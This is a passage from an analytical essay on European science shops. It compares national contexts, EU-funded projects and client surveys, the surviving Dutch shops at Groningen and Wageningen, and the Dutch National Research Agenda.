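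The loss of a director fits the closures at Delft and Nijmegen well. Someone who has run a shop for many years knows which professors will supervise a difficult project and which administrators to call, and the shop loses much of this knowledge when that person leaves. An empty post is also easier to cut than an occupied one. But Leiden lost its budget while its coordinators were still there, so a shop could close without first losing its director. Ree's long career at Groningen is equally hard to interpret, because Ree may have saved the shop or may have kept the job because the shop was saved.

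All this is based on a handful of cases, and mostly on what former employees told Farkas. The administrators who closed the shops might well describe the decisions differently, and coordinators who lost their jobs have a motive to blame politics.

### A comparison of six countries

Differences between individual shops can't explain why nearly all of Germany's closed while Denmark's stayed open. Fischer and colleagues looked for national causes by comparing Austria, Denmark, Germany, Romania, Spain and the United Kingdom. Teams in each country interviewed experts and read the existing literature and policy documents. From this material they identified four factors that influence how well science shops and civil society groups work together:

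- the condition of civil society, including whether groups need research and can say what they need;
- political culture, including whether people discuss the relation between science and society and have heard of science shops;
- resources, meaning money and staff and the terms on which shops can get them;
- science policy, including whether the government wants a dialogue with the public and sees a place for science shops in it.

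Denmark did well on the first two. The state had supported associations since the constitution of 1849, and the average adult belonged to 3.4 of them. The Danes also often consulted the public about technology, and they developed the consensus conference, in which ordinary citizens debate a new technology and its effects on society. Science shops were therefore easy to explain there, and universities accepted them as a normal way for the public to take part in science.

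German shops had fewer suitable associations to work with. The Nazis had destroyed the country's associations, and after the war the non-profit sector consisted mostly of sports and leisure clubs and very large welfare organisations that worked closely with the state. The shops therefore depended on the new protest movements, but many small groups distrusted academic science as knowledge that served the ruling class and did not expect it to solve practical problems. When the movements declined in the late 1980s and the 1990s, the organisations that came out of them, such as the Green Party and Greenpeace, found their own experts. The shops thus lost their best clients and their main supporters at about the same time. The welfare organisations might have replaced them, but apart from the one in Bonn, the German shops rarely worked with them.

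The clients' own expertise therefore explains the closures in Germany better than those in the Netherlands. Dutch shops lost some of the same kinds of client, but they still had others, such as housing associations and patients' groups, and universities funded most of the shops.

Science shops started late in Austria, Britain and Romania. In Austria, small organisations independent of the churches and political parties appeared only in the 1980s, and they needed research they could not do themselves. British Conservative governments praised volunteers but made policy mainly for business, and science shops struggled until the 1990s, when government agencies and the Nuffield Foundation, a charity, helped start some. These shops grew out of voluntary work more than protest, and they got on better with the authorities. Romania's civil society was weak after the dictatorship, but its universities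 were being reformed and open to new ideas. Dutch science shops and a Dutch ministry helped set up shops there. A similar attempt in the Czech Republic did not get past the planning stage.

In Spain hardly anyone knew the term "science shop", so nobody could say how many there were. Only a third of adults belonged to any association. In a 1999 survey, 7 per cent of Spaniards said they often discussed politics, compared with 21 per cent of Danes. The larger unions did their own research, and the government's efforts to connect universities with society went almost entirely into offices that served businesses.

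The six countries looked similar on the other two factors, funding and science policy. Money was short, and governments that spoke of a "knowledge society" mostly meant cooperation between universities and companies. By this reasoning, these two factors put pressure on shops everywhere, and differences in civil society and political culture must explain why the shops' histories varied between countries.

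The argument about Denmark is persuasive, but the comparison has gaps. It leaves out France, where every shop closed, and the Netherlands, where the most survived. The project's detailed case studies were of successful cooperation, so they are less suited to explaining why shops closed. Funding was also less uniform than the argument requires. Fischer and colleagues themselves report that only the Dutch shops, the Danish shops and one German shop received money for basic running costs. The others relied on funding for individual projects, and they often failed to qualify for grants because their work was not quite science, education, charity or social work.

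The science shops that lasted were largely those with basic funding. In Denmark, the effects of the country's associations and its steady funding are hard to separate, since a country that values public participation is more likely to pay for it. In Germany, though, an environmental advice office in Berlin survived because a university paid all its costs, while some twenty other shops had closed in the same political culture. The shop in Bonn had no such support and earned part of its income by selling careers advice.

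## European funding and the studies of what clients did with the results, 1999 to 2021

The European Commission began paying for science shop projects in 1999, by which time several Dutch shops had lost their funding. It paid for studies, conferences, an international network and the first years of new shops, always for a fixed period. This did not replace the lost funding, because the shops that closed had mostly needed a permanent salary for a mediator. European programmes also financed most of the later research on whether the shops' work was useful to clients.

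### Why the Commission took an interest

In *WP4 Case Study Report*, Dorland and Jørgensen (2016) trace the European projects to a few contacts around 1997. Jørgensen was running the science shop at the Technical University of Denmark when Richard Sclove, an American researcher who knew similar groups in the United States, put him in touch with Henk Mulder in Groningen. At about the same time, a Commission official approached the Dutch network of shops and encouraged it to apply for a grant with shops abroad. Jørgensen took part in the events he describes, but Dorland had no earlier connection with the shops.

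According to CORDIS, the Commission thought that the shops needed some representation at European level to help them make the most of their limited resources, start new shops and give local communities a voice in debates about research. In a brochure, the European Commission (2003) argued that the shops' mix of the local and the pan-European made them candidates for EU support. The shops also suited existing Commission policy. In 2000 the Commission had argued, in a passage quoted in Living Knowledge's *Science Shops and policy makers*, that research would match people's needs better if patients' associations, transport users and consumer groups helped to define it. One of the numbered actions in its Science and Society Action Plan of December 2001 was devoted to science shops.

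The support was also cheap. ISSNET, a project to build the international network, received 400,000 euros for thirteen organisations in nine countries, not much more than the budget Leiden's shop alone had lost. The Commission could support the idea for a few years without taking responsibility for any particular shop, while a university had to weigh its shop against its other departments every year.

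National governments offered science shops little alternative to European support. *Democratic Governance through Interaction between NGOs, Universities and Science Shops* (Jørgensen, Hall and colleagues, 2004) found no legislation on science shops in any of the countries it covered. Because national policy favoured business, some shops felt pressed to take commercial clients.

### A network without an office

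The first project, SCIPAS, ran from 1999 to 2001 and compared the existing shops. It ended with a conference in Leuven, where the participants founded the international network Living Knowledge on the last day. Dorland and Jørgensen describe a network with no employees, funds, office or board. The members shared the work, and the Bonn shop ran the contact point. About 400 people and organisations subscribed to the mailing list. Around 30 shops had taken part in the network's projects, but only five to ten had been partners in most of them.

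This small core was good at winning grants. ISSNET followed in 2003, and from 2005 to 2008 the TRAMS project trained and mentored people who wanted to open science shops. An application from a network carried more weight than one from a single shop, but some funding calls required a legal entity, and Living Knowledge was not one.

It was less successful at getting shops to share their results. During SCIPAS, the Loka Institute, an American organisation that promotes community-based research, built a central online database for reports, but the shops never entered any. Leydesdorff and Ward thought the plan too ambitious and too centralised, because each shop needed to present its reports as the work of its own university. A mediator with forty requests waiting also had little to gain from adding old reports to a foreign database.

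The Dutch science shops inspired CURA, a Canadian funding programme for joint research by universities and communities. Several French regions then modelled their own schemes on CURA, after every science shop in France had closed. The French schemes attracted so many proposals that they funded less than a third of them.

### The new shops

Romania was among the first countries to get new shops with foreign help. InterMEDIU, the shop at the Technical University of Iasi, grew out of a cooperation agreement with Groningen. In its pilot project, students asked residents about their drinking water, compared the complaints with conditions at the treatment plants and helped organise a public debate. Later, at the request of an environmental group, a student studied the waste water that a yeast producer released into the river Siret. The group used the results to inform its members and local people.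 The Romanian shops also accepted small firms and local authorities, which had few other sources of research.

Dorland and Jørgensen consider these shops a success because they kept running without funding. But they also report finding no relevant activity to observe in Romania during their study. The shops may have survived mainly in the sense that someone at the university would still answer a request.

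The most systematic attempt to start new shops was PERARES, which ran from May 2010 to October 2014 with Mulder as coordinator. Experienced mediators advised new mediators in ten places. Each newcomer assessed the likely demand and the supply of students, looked for a base and continuing funds, set up an advisory board and tried pilot projects. About 130 people attended the project's five summer schools.

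PERARES's *Final Report Summary* shows that "ten new shops" is a generous description of what existed when the grant ended. Universities in Cyprus, Crete, Stavanger, Cambridge and Lyon had shops, and Lyon had secured national money for three years. The Sardinian shop had become an association. An association in Grenoble had opened a shop but found it hard to work with the university. An independent research institute in Estonia was beginning to cooperate with the University of Tartu so that its shop could continue. An existing programme in Dublin had added science shop projects, and an NGO in Israel had brought universities together and carried out pilots.

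There seems to be no published count of how many of these shops outlived the grant. Two years later, Dorland and Jørgensen wrote that new shops outside universities seemed to fail, while those on the Dutch university model did relatively better, but they gave no numbers. The PERARES partners had similarly concluded that starting a shop without a university's active cooperation was "quite complicated". The earlier closures in Zeeland and France fit this view, and the same difficulty would have put at least the shops in Grenoble, Estonia and Israel at a disadvantage.

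Long-established shops closed too. The shop at the Technical University of Denmark had been open since 1985 and had belonged to the network from the start. It closed in 2012, halfway through PERARES, when Jørgensen moved to Aalborg University. By then the other Danish shops had more or less stopped working. Denmark's many associations and steady funding had kept its shops open through the years when most of Germany's closed, but evidently could not do so permanently.

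PERARES also tested whether people would bring questions to a website. Between December 2011 and March 2012, the partners ran five online debates on nanotechnology, covering themes such as cancer treatment, renewable energy and food labelling. The five debates drew 27 comments in total. A debate on domestic violence drew 24, and one on urban food gardens drew four. The editors distilled 23 research questions from the whole series, and people took up questions in four areas. For example, a student in Cambridge worked with a women's aid organisation on how the recession had affected victims of domestic violence.

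The partners concluded that it is difficult to make a topic that comes from science engaging to the public. Mediators normally work out a question face to face with an organised group, but the people online were scattered and had less definite questions. The result is further evidence against the founders' belief in latent social demand, since a place to ask was available in several countries at once and hardly anyone used it.

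### Twenty-one chosen cases

INTERACTS, which ran in 2002 and 2003, was the first European project to look closely at what the shops' work had done for clients. Jørgensen and colleagues report on 21 projects by 16 shops in Austria, Denmark, Germany, Romania, Spain and Britain. Twelve came from university-based shops and nine from community-based ones, and all concerned either the environment or social welfare. According to CORDIS, the plan was to interview researchers and people from NGOs and science shops.

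Some clients wanted a problem analysed or a solution developed, and others wanted to know how a government project would affect them. Many wanted an outsider to evaluate a service they ran. In Wolverhampton, an undergraduate studied a befriending service for older people, and new coordinators have used the report as a guide. In the Tyrol, researchers and two medical students of Turkish origin evaluated lectures on heart disease for Turkish migrant women. Uses like these are modest and quite believable, and they did not depend on the client winning a dispute.

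The universities also benefited. After two students in Graz examined government subsidies for families, their department hired one of them, and the other published with the supervisor. At the Technical University of Denmark, repeated requests from NGOs led to a new area of teaching and research on organic food. Researchers had looked for this kind of influence in Amsterdam twenty years earlier, and there too it came from similar questions building up over time.

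According to Leydesdorff and Ward, who worked on INTERACTS as subcontractors, the shops had put these projects forward as examples of best practice. A shop with fifty finished projects can nearly always find two or three good ones. The cases therefore show what a science shop can do for a client, but not how often this happens, and they are a poor guide to why projects fail.

Jørgensen and colleagues defended their method by arguing that close description shows how cooperation works, which a survey would miss. That is true, but close description of a few bad projects would have shown this too. They also stated that INTERACTS was meant to generate policy and advocate action at European level. Several partners ran science shops, so they had an interest in the recommendations, which included more money and recognition for the shops.

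Even some of the best cases had uncertain results. Danish students who tested a village's stinking ponds gave the municipality sound advice, but Leydesdorff and Ward could only imagine that the municipality might follow it one day, perhaps after the next elections. In Berlin, an NGO obtained an expert report for its lawsuit against a tunnel under the Tiergarten park. The project led to conflicts among the NGOs involved, and a second case in the collection tried to help such groups cooperate.

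### Reports that nobody could find

Leydesdorff and Ward also searched the internet and scientific citation databases for traces of the 21 projects, to see how visible the results, clients and researchers were. They found doctoral theses and some international publications in the German and Spanish cases. But the shops' own reports were "suspiciously absent".

They attribute this partly to how universities handle such work. A report or master's thesis counts as grey literature, and a scientist who wants to publish the findings has to rework them. The article then belongs to the scientist's department and need not mention the science shop. Some reports had been linked to the web pages of assistants or professors, and those pages disappeared when their owners left. Many supervisors had temporary posts, so the shops could have foreseen this.

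Leydesdorff and Ward did not publish a count of the missing reports, and a web search from the early 2000s is weak evidence of what is available now. Their practical point still holds, because an archived report would let the students claim some of the credit if the municipality ever cleans the ponds. Without one, outsiders cannot tell a successful project from a useless one. Leydesdorff and Ward suggested that funders make online publication a condition of further funding.

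The missing reports also weaken any later study of the shops, because researchers need a full list of projects to draw a random sample. If they can trace only the projects that people remember, their sample will favour the successful ones, even if unintentionally.

### What clients said in 2019

The largest of these follow-ups, *Community Based Research (CBR) Student Projects* (De Marrée, De Donder and colleagues, 2019), surveyed organisations that had worked with students at three institutions. The Free University of Brussels (VUB) had a science shop that arranged master's theses. Wageningen had an older shop with about 35,000 euros for each project. Lahti University of Applied Sciences in Finland had no science shop, and its lecturers dealt with outside organisations themselves.

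The researchers wrote to 222 organisations, and about a third replied. They report 72 replies in one place and 78 in another, possibly because some people did not finish the questionnaire. They also interviewed 23 of the organisations by telephone.

In Wageningen, 91 per cent of respondents said the results had improved their understanding of the subject, compared with 69 per cent in Lahti and 62 per cent in Brussels. The table shows how they used the results and whether the research achieved what they wanted.

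| | Brussels | Wageningen | Lahti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the results in internal communication | 64% | 77% | 50% |
| Used them in policy work or policy documents | 44% | 45% | 6% |
| Wrote an article | 31% | 64% | 25% |
| Followed up with more research | 11% | 18% | 31% |
| Goals reached | 53% | 64% | 44% |
| Goals not reached | 15% | 32% | 6% |
| No longer knew | 32% | 5% | 50% |

The most common use was to tell colleagues and members about the findings. In interviews, clients also mentioned training materials, grant applications, exhibitions and changes to their own strategy. These uses are probably more typical of a science shop's work than the runway dispute in Limburg.

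The percentages mean that about 39 of the 72 organisations had reached their goals, 13 had not, and 20 could not remember. Those 39 are fewer than one in five of the organisations that De Marrée and colleagues approached. The true share is surely higher, since some satisfied clients will have ignored the email. But the survey cannot show how much higher, because clients who got something out of a project have more reason to reply.

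Two other features of the design also favour positive results. The researchers included only projects in which the student had passed, so clients were not asked about projects that a student had abandoned. In Brussels and Wageningen, the science shop itself invited the clients, often through someone they knew. Of these clients, 84 per cent said that the shop had added value, but some may have said so out of politeness.

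The design of a survey like this discourages complaints, so the complaints it does record are more informative. In Brussels, 16 per cent were dissatisfied with their contact with the student, and half of those interviewed said they had heard too little. Some had waited several years for a student to choose their question. Almost half of the interviewees thought the supervision was inadequate. One client kept a paper from the public because the student had not sufficiently anonymised the people in it.

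No one was dissatisfied with student contact in Wageningen, where the client, the students and the project leader met at least at the beginning, middle and end of a project. Nearly all the Brussels clients liked the idea of a meeting halfway, at least when problems arose, and the Brussels shop decided to introduce one in 2019. Such a meeting takes little effort and addresses a common problem. This is also one of the few cases in which an evaluation visibly changed how a shop worked.

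Clients also wanted help after the research was finished. A third of those interviewed in Wageningen needed support to put the results into practice or had not yet managed it. Three-quarters of Wageningen's clients were voluntary organisations, and among those that had missed their goals, half gave internal reasons such as a lack of time. De Marrée and colleagues wondered whether such help was the shop's job, and whether the shops had raised expectations too high. But Mulder's own procedure includes helping clients use the results, and a voluntary group with nobody to act on a good report gains little from the research.

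### Lahti as a comparison

Lahti seems to offer the comparison that the other studies lacked. Among clients who could remember, 88 per cent in Lahti had reached their goals, compared with 78 per cent in Brussels and 67 per cent in Wageningen. Lahti's clients were also the most likely to report gaining useful academic contacts. Taken at face value, these results suggest that organisations do better without a science shop.

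The 88 per cent, however, seems to be seven organisations out of eight. Lahti's clients were also much larger, averaging 34 paid staff, while Wageningen's had little more than one. An organisation with 34 staff can telephone a lecturer, host a student for months and use the findings. The comparison supports the Dutch trade unions' finding in the 1980s that well-equipped clients can manage without a mediator. It does not show how Wageningen's small clients would have fared if they had had to find a lecturer alone.

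The comparison is also between two ways of getting research done. None of the studies followed groups that had a question but got no research, so nobody can say how many clients would have found the answer elsewhere or persuaded the council with the arguments they already had.

One Belgian client's account suggests that working with a science shop can help an organisation build its own research contacts, a benefit that a survey of single projects could easily miss. This small health organisation had completed 16 projects through the Brussels shop. Several students had worked on parental abuse, a subject with very little earlier research. By 2019 the organisation was working with research centres at every Flemish university, and it found the science shop "less and less necessary". Critics in 1982 had feared that clients would come to depend on experts, but this client had acquired enough contacts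 to choose which experts it worked with.

### How the shops graded themselves

InSPIRES, a later European project, tried to make evaluation routine. Its partners built an online platform where clients, students, scientists and project managers rated statements about their project on a seven-point scale at the start, middle and end, and again six months afterwards. Gresle and Jimeno (2021) report the combined scores for 58 projects in *Comparative assessment between the existing impact evaluation methodologies and the innovative methodology*.

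The overall average rating was 5.59 out of 7. Clients gave the highest ratings, averaging 6.05, and project managers the lowest, averaging 5.35. The overall average fell from 5.96 at the start to 4.95 six months after the end. Managers gave their lowest ratings, 4.17, to statements about lasting change. People may have become less optimistic once they were judging results instead of plans. But the questions also differed at each stage, so the fall may partly reflect harder questions.

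Some of the figures are based on very few people's ratings. Gresle and Jimeno highlight several statements that clients rated a perfect 7, including one that the project had answered the community's needs. A similar statement, about the community's initial demands, scored 5.80, and the two together averaged 5.82. Dozens of people must therefore have rated the second statement for every one who rated the first.

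All the projects belonged to InSPIRES partners or recipients of its grants, and the participants were rating their own projects. Such scores can help a team notice that its students are less happy than its scientists. They are weak evidence that the projects achieved anything, because a project can be pleasant and well organised without making progress on the client's problem.

Gresle and Jimeno also asked 13 science shops and similar units about their evaluation habits, and all 13 replied. Eight of the units dated from 2017 or later, about when InSPIRES began. Only two said that evaluation was fully part of their work, and about five felt that it meant being judged. Twelve called the new method useful, but eight were unsure whether they would use it again. PERARES had also produced evaluation forms, which shops had struggled to use systematically. The usual obstacle was time, which shops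 also needed for finding students to work with new clients.

### The review of 26 articles

The InSPIRES team also carried out a systematic review, a literature search that follows fixed rules. They searched eight databases for articles that used the term "science shop" or its French or Spanish equivalent. The search produced 94 records, and 26 peer-reviewed journal articles remained after the team removed duplicates and unsuitable items. About five of these dealt with impact. Only one described an actual research project, van den Berg's work on wind turbines. Gresle and Jimeno write that the review found a clear lack of empirical studies of what science shops achieve.

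That conclusion is sound, but the small number of articles is a poorer measure of the shops' own output. The team left out everything in Dutch, although no country has had more science shops than the Netherlands. It also left out project reports and other grey literature, which contain most of the shops' results, and could not find research that began with a client's question but never mentioned the shop.

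### Measuring student work for a local client

The review team warned against judging the shops by their publications. Students, often undergraduates, do much of the research, and course projects seldom lead to published articles, at science shops or elsewhere. Many useful answers also have too little scientific interest for a journal. For example, a tenants' association may need to know whether one wall is too cold. A shop that aimed for publications would have to favour questions of scientific interest and turn away routine ones.

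This is a good reply, though it does not excuse the missing reports. Van den Berg's results helped residents in other countries because those residents could read them. A student report can also help people elsewhere, on a smaller scale, if it is online and states who asked the question, what the student did and how far the answer can be trusted. So it seems fair to expect every report to be public and easy to find, and to treat a journal article as a welcome extra.

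PERARES also did a cost-benefit analysis and concluded that both large and small science shops can be economically efficient. The analysis counted only direct costs and benefits because indirect ones are so hard to price. It therefore left out most of what clients and students say they value, including contacts, skills and a stronger position in an argument.

A fairer test would start from what the client wanted. The mediator already asks at the intake meeting what the client would do with an answer, and could write the reply down. A year or more after the report, someone from outside the shop could check whether the answer arrived in time and what the client did with it. They could use letters and council minutes as well as the client's memory, because a third of the Brussels clients no longer knew whether they had reached their goals.

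A science shop's success should not depend on whether the client won, because a shop credited only for victories would have a reason to tell clients what they wanted to hear. Mulder helped the residents of Steenwijk even though he contradicted part of their case.

The count would also have to include the failures: requests the shop turned down, projects that students gave up and questions that nobody took. Following up the clients whose questions nobody took could supply the missing comparison by showing how they fared without the research. In Brussels, some suitable questions waited for years, and the Twente shop dropped 37 in a single year. The comparison would be imperfect, since students choose the more attractive questions, but it would be much better than none. Single shops handle too few projects, so several would have to pool their records, which they have so far been reluctant to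 do.

Wageningen's shop did agree to one part of it. On the advice of the university's board, the shop planned from 2019 to ask each client, three years after a project, what had become of the results.

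## The surviving Dutch shops and the national call for research questions

The science shops at Groningen and Wageningen survived the closures of the 1980s and 1990s. Groningen has a small staff who pass about a hundred questions a year to students. Wageningen takes on far fewer and involves researchers as well as students. In 2015 the main Dutch research organisations invited everyone in the country to send in questions for a national research agenda.

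### A hundred questions on 3.5 posts

Groningen has shops in five faculties: science and engineering, medicine, education, arts, and philosophy. According to the University of Groningen's *The Science Shops, past and present*, the university started with five shops in 1979 and has since opened new ones, merged others, and lost some to budget cuts. Physics and chemistry no longer have their own. Mulder, who joined the chemistry shop shortly before its rescue in 1990, now works for the science and engineering shop.

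In May 2025 Mulder counted eleven employees who shared 3.5 full-time posts. The faculties pay the mediators, and the central administration pays for a chairperson and a communications officer. About 150 students a year, roughly 3 per cent of a year's cohort, work on about 100 questions.

That makes about 29 questions for each full-time post, or a week and a half of paid time per question, from the first meeting to the final evaluation. The actual time per question is probably lower, because staff also spend paid time on publicity and annual reports.

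This calculation leaves out the hours of students and their supervisors, which make up most of the work. Annemarie Rodenhuis needed 140 hours for her report on the tunnel in Nijverdal. If each of Groningen's 150 students worked that long, together they would put in almost thirteen full-time years, more than three times as much as the shops' staff. A master's thesis takes much longer. Supervision adds further hours, although Mulder told Corporaal (2024), in *‘We can always have a cup of coffee’*, that supervisors have to guide students anyway.

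In *Making the connection*, an Irish newspaper article apparently from about 2009, Mulder told O'Connell that the shops had about 0.07 per cent of the university's budget and reached about 3.5 per cent of its students. The budget share presumably leaves out supervision too. Comparing the two percentages makes the shops look more efficient than they are, because a student counts as reached after one project in a whole degree.

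The University of Groningen reports much higher numbers for 2025: 298 questions, 709 students and 113 open-access publications. This is probably because the count includes partner organisations, among them the university's sustainability office, a student-run legal advice service, and a network that connects students at several institutions with problems in the city. Dividing 298 by 3.5 would credit the shops' staff with projects that other people organised.

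The publications include at least 25 reading guides to books, news items from the sustainability office and Mulder's own blog post about science shops. Others are closer to what the founders had in mind. The foundation Huize Aarde, for example, was campaigning about PFAS, a group of more than 10,000 long-lasting fluorine compounds found in products such as raincoats and frying pans. One student reviewed possible substitutes in textiles and found that few matched the combination of properties that PFAS offer, which makes PFAS harder to replace in firefighters' clothing than in outdoor wear. Another student reviewed research on childhood vaccination and found plausible to strong evidence that PFAS in the blood weaken the immune response to every vaccine in the national programme. A magazine for environmental professionals published these and other articles from the campaign in February 2026.

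Both were literature studies, which fit a student's timetable and need no laboratory. A family that wanted its own garden tested for PFAS would be harder to help. Mulder writes that a project may need outside money if it requires professional researchers and is unlikely to teach students anything or lead to a publication. This would still apply to the routine soil tests that bored chemists in the 1980s.

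Some clients have no campaign or opponent. The University of Groningen's *Annual Report 2025* (2026; English edition of the *Jaarbericht*) describes a small museum in Drenthe that wanted to know where its carved church panelling came from. A priest had bought the eighteen metres of panelling one night at a roadside in East Germany. Four art history students took up the question.

The shops could probably attract more requests than they can handle. They have started making videos about their work, but Mulder and his colleague Yorick Karseboom told Corporaal that becoming too well known was a risk. The founders had worried that people had nowhere to bring their questions, but at Groningen the bigger shortage now seems to be of mediators' time.

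### Larger projects at Wageningen

Lèneke Pfeiffer, who works at the Wageningen shop, said in an interview published by WUR that it survived because the university's executive board kept paying for it. Many other universities, she said, closed their shops when the government withdrew its funding.

In 2022 the Wageningen science shop (Wetenschapswinkel) received 68 requests. The staff answered or referred 52 at once and held intake meetings about the other 16, of which 11 became projects. The shop finished 18 projects that year, with 207 students and 48 researchers. Each project had an average of more than eleven students and two or three researchers, whereas a question at Groningen gets one or two students.

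The Wageningen shop can spend up to 35,000 euros on a project. Its annual overview gives the 2022 budget as 424,000 euros in one place and 389,347 in another. The higher figure matches the university's 2020 contribution, so it may be left over from an earlier edition. Based on the lower figure, the shop spent about 21,600 euros per finished project. If a full-time post at Groningen costs 100,000 euros a year, mediation there costs about 3,500 euros per question. The difference is partly because one student's literature review counts as a question at Groningen, while a Wageningen project can involve a group of students, several researchers and the local council.

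One such project began when De Regenboog Groep, an Amsterdam charity, noticed that more people were asking for help after losing their homes through divorce or job loss. Official services assumed that these people could look after themselves and turned them away. Students and researchers studied the problem with policymakers and people who had been homeless, and national radio covered the results. In Driebergen, residents who helped look after a stream in their street asked what they could do now that it kept running dry. The project produced a management plan, which the group gave to a member of the municipal executive in September 2022.

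The shop also went back to clients after three years, as planned. In interviews about projects that had ended in 2019, clients said that the cooperation had made them feel stronger and that they liked the students' fresh view. Pfeiffer said that in most cases the people involved had done something with the results. But the shop gives no numbers, so the follow-up does not show how many clients achieved what they wanted.

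Demand at Wageningen has grown too. According to the shop's selection rules, WUR's *Selectiecriteria Wetenschapswinkelprojecten*, more requests arrive than the staff can accept. They give priority to projects whose clients have a clear plan for using the results, and to those involving research groups that have seldom worked with the shop. The preference for new research groups helps the shop keep support across the university, which might have helped Leiden's shop. However, it also makes a client's chances depend partly on which research groups are underrepresented.

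### The cuts after 2024

Dutch universities are again short of money. Erasmus Magazine's *Budget cut consequences* (2025) reports Rathenau Institute figures showing government spending on research and development falling from 9.7 billion euros in 2024 to 8.4 billion in 2029. In September 2025 the government also cut universities' compensation for inflation in 2026 by up to 25 million euros, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Irreversible damage’ feared after further Dutch budget cuts* (2025).

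Wageningen has to save 80 million euros, about half of it in the university and the rest in its applied research institutes. The Dutch government told parliament that the causes included falling student numbers and that Wageningen was already operating at a loss before the cuts. The campus magazine Resource (2025) expected 130 to 180 job losses.

The Wageningen shop still exists but may be doing less. WUR's *Research for and with society* describes a service that connects questions with the university's experts and helps people interpret existing research. It presents projects as completed work and offers no money for new ones. This may be a loose description of the old service, but if it is accurate, the shop still gives the advice that most applicants used to receive but no longer does the projects that made it unusual.

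Groningen's shops look safer. All five were open in June 2026, and the one in the arts faculty had taken on a new project manager the previous August, even though the university was making deep cuts. The costs are spread over five faculties, so a cut in one of them would not close all the shops. The university's sustainability office had a more direct defence against cuts, which a science shop could hardly match. A master's student calculated for the office that green measures had saved the university about 18 million euros between 2020 and 2024.

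Utrecht's biology shop was also still describing its procedure to clients in 2025. There seems to be no recent count to compare with the 33 shops that Farkas found in the late 1990s. Future funding is also uncertain. According to Holland High Tech's *Perspectief programme to end* (2026), the government now wants to reverse cuts to higher education and research, but it is ending a twenty-year-old programme in which researchers worked with companies and social organisations.

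### 11,700 questions

The Dutch National Research Agenda began with a government request in November 2014 to the Knowledge Coalition, a group of universities, research institutes, funders and employers' organisations. The coalition decided to consult the public, and in April 2015 anyone living in the Netherlands could submit a question on a website, with an explanation and a few keywords. A popular television talk show appealed for questions and had celebrities say what they would ask a scientist.

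*From Vision for Science to Dutch National Research Agenda in 365 days*, by the agenda's Steering Committee, reports a total of 11,700 questions, 7,080 from individuals and 4,620 from organisations, including universities and companies. The result surprised the Dutch government and far exceeded the response to the European science shops' online debates a few years earlier.

The website required much less of people than a science shop does. They did not have to belong to a group, have a problem or explain what they would do with an answer. Technopolis Group's examples range from how to preserve biodiversity to whether there is alien life. The call showed that thousands of people will submit a question when television invites them to. It did not show how many of them needed research, so it does not prove the founders' latent social demand.

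The organisers had planned to assess every question, but there were too many, so software first sorted them into groups. Five juries appointed by the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences and the Young Academy, its counterpart for younger researchers, then rearranged these into 248 clusters and wrote one overarching question for each. Each overarching question had to be challenging, ground-breaking and researchable within ten years. It also needed leading Dutch research groups able to work on it, or a good case for creating them.

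About 900 people discussed the clusters at three conferences in June. The juries reduced the number of clusters to 195, and a writing group reduced it further to 140, an average of about 84 original questions per cluster.

Civil society organisations had little control over this. None had a seat on the steering committee, which did not want to add them because the members of the Knowledge Coalition would have to carry out the agenda. After complaints that it was unrepresentative, the committee set up a separate advisory group of people from such organisations. Outside groups had a stronger formal position at the Amsterdam science shop in the 1970s, where they held half the seats on the general board. Scientists were nervous, and some feared that ordinary citizens would decide what they studied.

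The government wanted a few priorities, but the organisers found it impossible to choose, partly because there was no extra money to divide and therefore little reason to disappoint anyone. Instead they drew up sixteen "routes", each linking several of the 140 questions around a larger theme. There are now 25 routes, each with its own network of researchers and social organisations.

Funding for the agenda came later, in 2018, when the government commissioned NWO, the national research council, to carry it out. Research Professional News' *The Dutch Research Agenda incorporates thousands of questions submitted by the public* puts the budget at 130 million euros a year, more than 300 times that of the Wageningen shop. The budget funds large research consortia on the routes, calls on themes chosen by ministries, and the networks themselves. A notice in the Staatscourant (2025), the official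 gazette, announced a further call for proposals that September. NWO also faces cuts, which Erasmus Magazine's *Minister Bruins cuts millions extra from NWO budget* puts at 8 million euros a year from 2026, rising to 21.9 million.

### What the people who asked received

Few of those who submitted a question seem to have received an answer through the agenda. More than half received invitations to lectures, public meetings or online forums, often from institutes working on a related subject. Some put their questions to researchers at a music festival. Seven hosted a scientist at home for a "living room lecture", but the organisers chose questions for these lectures that researchers had already answered. A popular science website also published a book with answers to some of the other questions.

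This was a friendly way to treat people, and the living room lectures were popular, but a science shop offers much more. Each of the 68 requests that reached Wageningen in 2022 led at least to an answer, a referral or a meeting.

Much of the difference comes from the agenda's purpose. The tenants with mould in their bedrooms could have submitted their question in 2015, but measuring the temperature of one wall is not ground-breaking research, so the juries could only have placed it in a broad cluster, perhaps on healthy housing. A consortium might then have spent several years on better ways to insulate old flats, and thousands of tenants might eventually have benefited. But the tenants' own association would still not have known whether to go to the tribunal. Amsterdam's science shop had the same difficulty when it began sorting its questions into general research areas.

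A science shop has the opposite weakness. It can have the tenants' wall measured, but the next association with a mould problem may have to start again, and a thesis student can't spend five years on insulation. The national agenda can pay for that kind of work, but it would serve people like the tenants better if the consortium had to test its methods in the homes of some of the people who submitted questions.

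Technopolis Group reports complaints that the organisers could have clustered the questions better, and that the agenda follows trends and leaves too little room for curiosity-driven research. Researchers, ministries and funders made nearly all the decisions after the website closed, and the tenants would complain about that instead.

### Why small groups avoid research funders

Civil society organisations can also look for research money themselves, by joining a consortium or answering a funder's call. In a 2021 article, *To support civil society organisations, research funders must listen to their needs*, Wouter van de Klippe asked why many do not. He interviewed representatives of small and medium-sized environmental groups, mostly Dutch, as part of a project to evaluate European research policy.

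They had plenty of questions. Some wanted to know how advertising by fossil fuel companies affects consumers and children, and others wanted to know how much pension funds invest in those companies. But it was hard to make such questions suit academics, whose careers depend on publications. Zaal had found much the same mismatch from the university's side in Amsterdam in the 1980s.

The other main obstacle was paperwork. Small groups could not afford staff to write proposals that would probably fail, so their directors often wrote them. One interviewee would rather have lost a third of the group's funding than keep writing "proposal after proposal". Writing proposals and reports could take up more than half of an organisation's working capacity. Most interviewees had never heard of "Responsible Research and Innovation", the European Commission's label for a policy meant to involve groups like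 theirs. Several also felt pressure to change their aims to fit a funder's project.

Van de Klippe concludes that this kind of funding favours large organisations and so widens the gap it is supposed to narrow. The complaint about proposals is easy to believe, but his evidence is limited to what environmental groups say about funders, who might describe the same calls differently. He also looked mainly at European policy, so his findings may not all apply to the Dutch agenda.

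The interviewees got most of their money from private foundations, which typically asked for only about two meetings a year to discuss progress. Van de Klippe recommends that research funders show similar trust, approach smaller groups and let them help design the calls. A science shop already spares its clients most of the paperwork, though it does less to ease the demands of academic careers. A national funder could reach many of these groups by paying for mediators. One per cent of the Dutch agenda's budget would fund about three shops the size of Wageningen's.

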